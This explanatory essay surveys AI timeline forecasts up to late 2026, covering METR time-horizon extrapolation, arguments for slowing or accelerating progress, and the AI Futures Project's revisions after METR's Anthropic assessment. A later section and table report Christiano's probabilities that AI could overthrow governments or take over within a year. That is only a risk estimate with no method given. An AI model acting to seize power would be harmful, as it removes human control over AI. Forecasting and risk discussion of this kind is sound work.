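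Kokotajlo had already made forecasts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI-generated propaganda did not increase as he had expected, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had expected it to do so in mid-2024. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict capabilities by taking steady trends seriously, but that this method doesn't work for politics.

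### From a time horizon to a date

To turn a trend into a date, forecasters rearrange the formula for doubling:

time needed = T · log₂(target / current).

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of 16 hours. Going from there to a 167-hour working month takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. Counting from the publication date, that would take about 12 months (until spring 2027) if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 24 months (until spring 2028) if it doubles every seven.

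The starting point is also uncertain because 16 hours is a lower bound. The table therefore starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's central estimate for that model is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
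| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

The arrival dates run from the summer of 2026, which has already passed, to the start of 2029. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, uncertainty about the starting point alone moves the date by 13 months. If we start from 12 hours, changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months also moves it by 13 months. An error in the starting measurement shifts the date more when the trend is slower, because each doubling takes seven months instead of 3.6.

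A stricter success rate pushes the date back further. The 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, so it must double 5.8 times to reach a working month. That would happen around the start of 2028 on the fast trend and in the second half of 2029 on the slow one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had called it unlikely that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. That forecast could still be right, but only if progress slows somewhat from the recent trend.

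These dates don't show when AI could replace an engineer or a researcher. The AI Futures Project used to forecast that by extending METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two weaknesses of the method: nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree about whether to assume faster-than-exponential growth. That assumption changes the forecast dates enormously.

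They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no benefit, so they estimate the doubling time of uplift minus one. A rise from 1.2 to 1.4 then counts as a doubling of the benefit. This is a better unit, but uplift is much harder to measure than time, as the conflicting estimates from inside Anthropic show.

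### Why growth might slow

The best general argument for a slowdown is that much of the recent progress came from increasing inputs that can't keep growing at the same rate. Wiblin reports that the world's supply of AI computing power triples every year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The remaining factor of 2.5 has to come from better chips and from devoting more of the existing chip-making capacity to AI, and that share can't grow much further once AI takes most of the capacity.

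Money could become a limit too. Wiblin estimates that technology companies were investing perhaps $600 billion in AI in 2026 and would need roughly that much revenue a year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course for a little over $200 billion. Investors can tolerate that gap while revenue multiplies every year, but probably not if growth slows before the gap closes.

A company can increase the computing power it spends on reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing power only while reinforcement learning uses a small share of that total. Suppose the share starts at 5%, and computing power for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.5-fold. The share would reach 14% after one year, 41% after two and 100% before the end of the third. From then on, computing power for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the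 total. If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth in capability since 2024, the earlier pace should return at about that point. The argument is sound, but predicting the date requires knowing the present share, and METR's latest trend estimate shows no slowdown yet.

Work that is hard to check could delay automation even if benchmark scores keep rising. Wiblin points out that software engineering is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what AI companies' staff do as AI takes it over. He thinks important tasks that are long and messy could lag many years behind. Such a lag would matter a great deal for forecasts of rapid acceleration, which depend on AI taking over research itself.

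### Why growth might speed up

The main argument for faster growth is that AI now helps to build better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help to double a company's overall pace, which METR thinks has roughly happened at Anthropic. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her calculation starts from the idea that capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute supplies a share c of normal growth and doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve

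(2 − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast for the total to double. This gives 2.5 times if c is one third and 3 times if it is one half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. To allow for uncertainty about METR's figures, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. With compute fixed, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour. She notes that this fits the 12-fold gains Anthropic's staff reported.

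The match is weaker support than it looks, because METR gave those staff polls very little weight and Cotra's result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. Under that assumption, which gives labour a weight of 0.5, labour would have to rise 6.3-fold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. The required rise would be 3.7-fold if the weight were 0.7 and 21-fold if it were 0.3.

The future pace of progress depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose each step in capability makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next step needs 1.2 times as much work. Each step then takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, an unlimited number of steps would fit into 30 months, although in reality some other limit would intervene. If the two numbers are reversed, each step takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and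 progress slows down even though AI keeps making researchers faster. Nobody has measured either number well enough to know which case applies.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture that he saw "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He said that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also putting far more money and attention into automating it.

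### The revisions of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward within days. The AI Futures Project made the most detailed revision, and its dates refer to three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
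- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

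They inferred from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They divided the doubled pace in METR's assessment by 1.2, the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI. In even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The speed-up is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, progress on the same measure had been only 17% of the forecast. The February result and the new one come from different methods, so they don't show how quickly the speed-up grew.

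The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One method uses "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
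| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, partly because they draw on the same information, most of it from inside Anthropic. METR's range also allows for a much smaller update. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, with AI still responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, as thezvi reports.

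Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. Their record over the preceding year is a reason for caution about the new dates. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is sensible to revise forecasts on new evidence, but shifts of years within a few months show that these dates are not yet precise.

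Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The policy defines that threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

Christiano has given separate probabilities for what AI will be able to do and for whether it will take over. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, that within a year companies could build superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He puts the chance that AI will actually take over next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most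 careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes the chance of a takeover as something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can, but gives no date. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

### Those who moved less

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He changed his forecast only slightly after METR's assessment because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months, and he thinks others should have believed them sooner. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

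Others doubt the evidence itself. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought METR's assessment was "missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. It also cites OpenAI's richer data, which showed only a small increase in the pace of its models. Naam did not shorten his forecast either, because agents' 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks had grown far more slowly than *AI 2027* assumed.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with longer timelines, debated Kokotajlo in late November, and they disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

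| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% next year |
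| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

One outcome is weak evidence for choosing between a 20% forecast and a 50% one, so Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts could both be reasonable whatever happens. Forecasts of intermediate steps are more informative. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

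The AI Futures Project's 2027 date and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but both forecasters are calling for a slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down, a missed date won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technical trend. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was wrong about politics.
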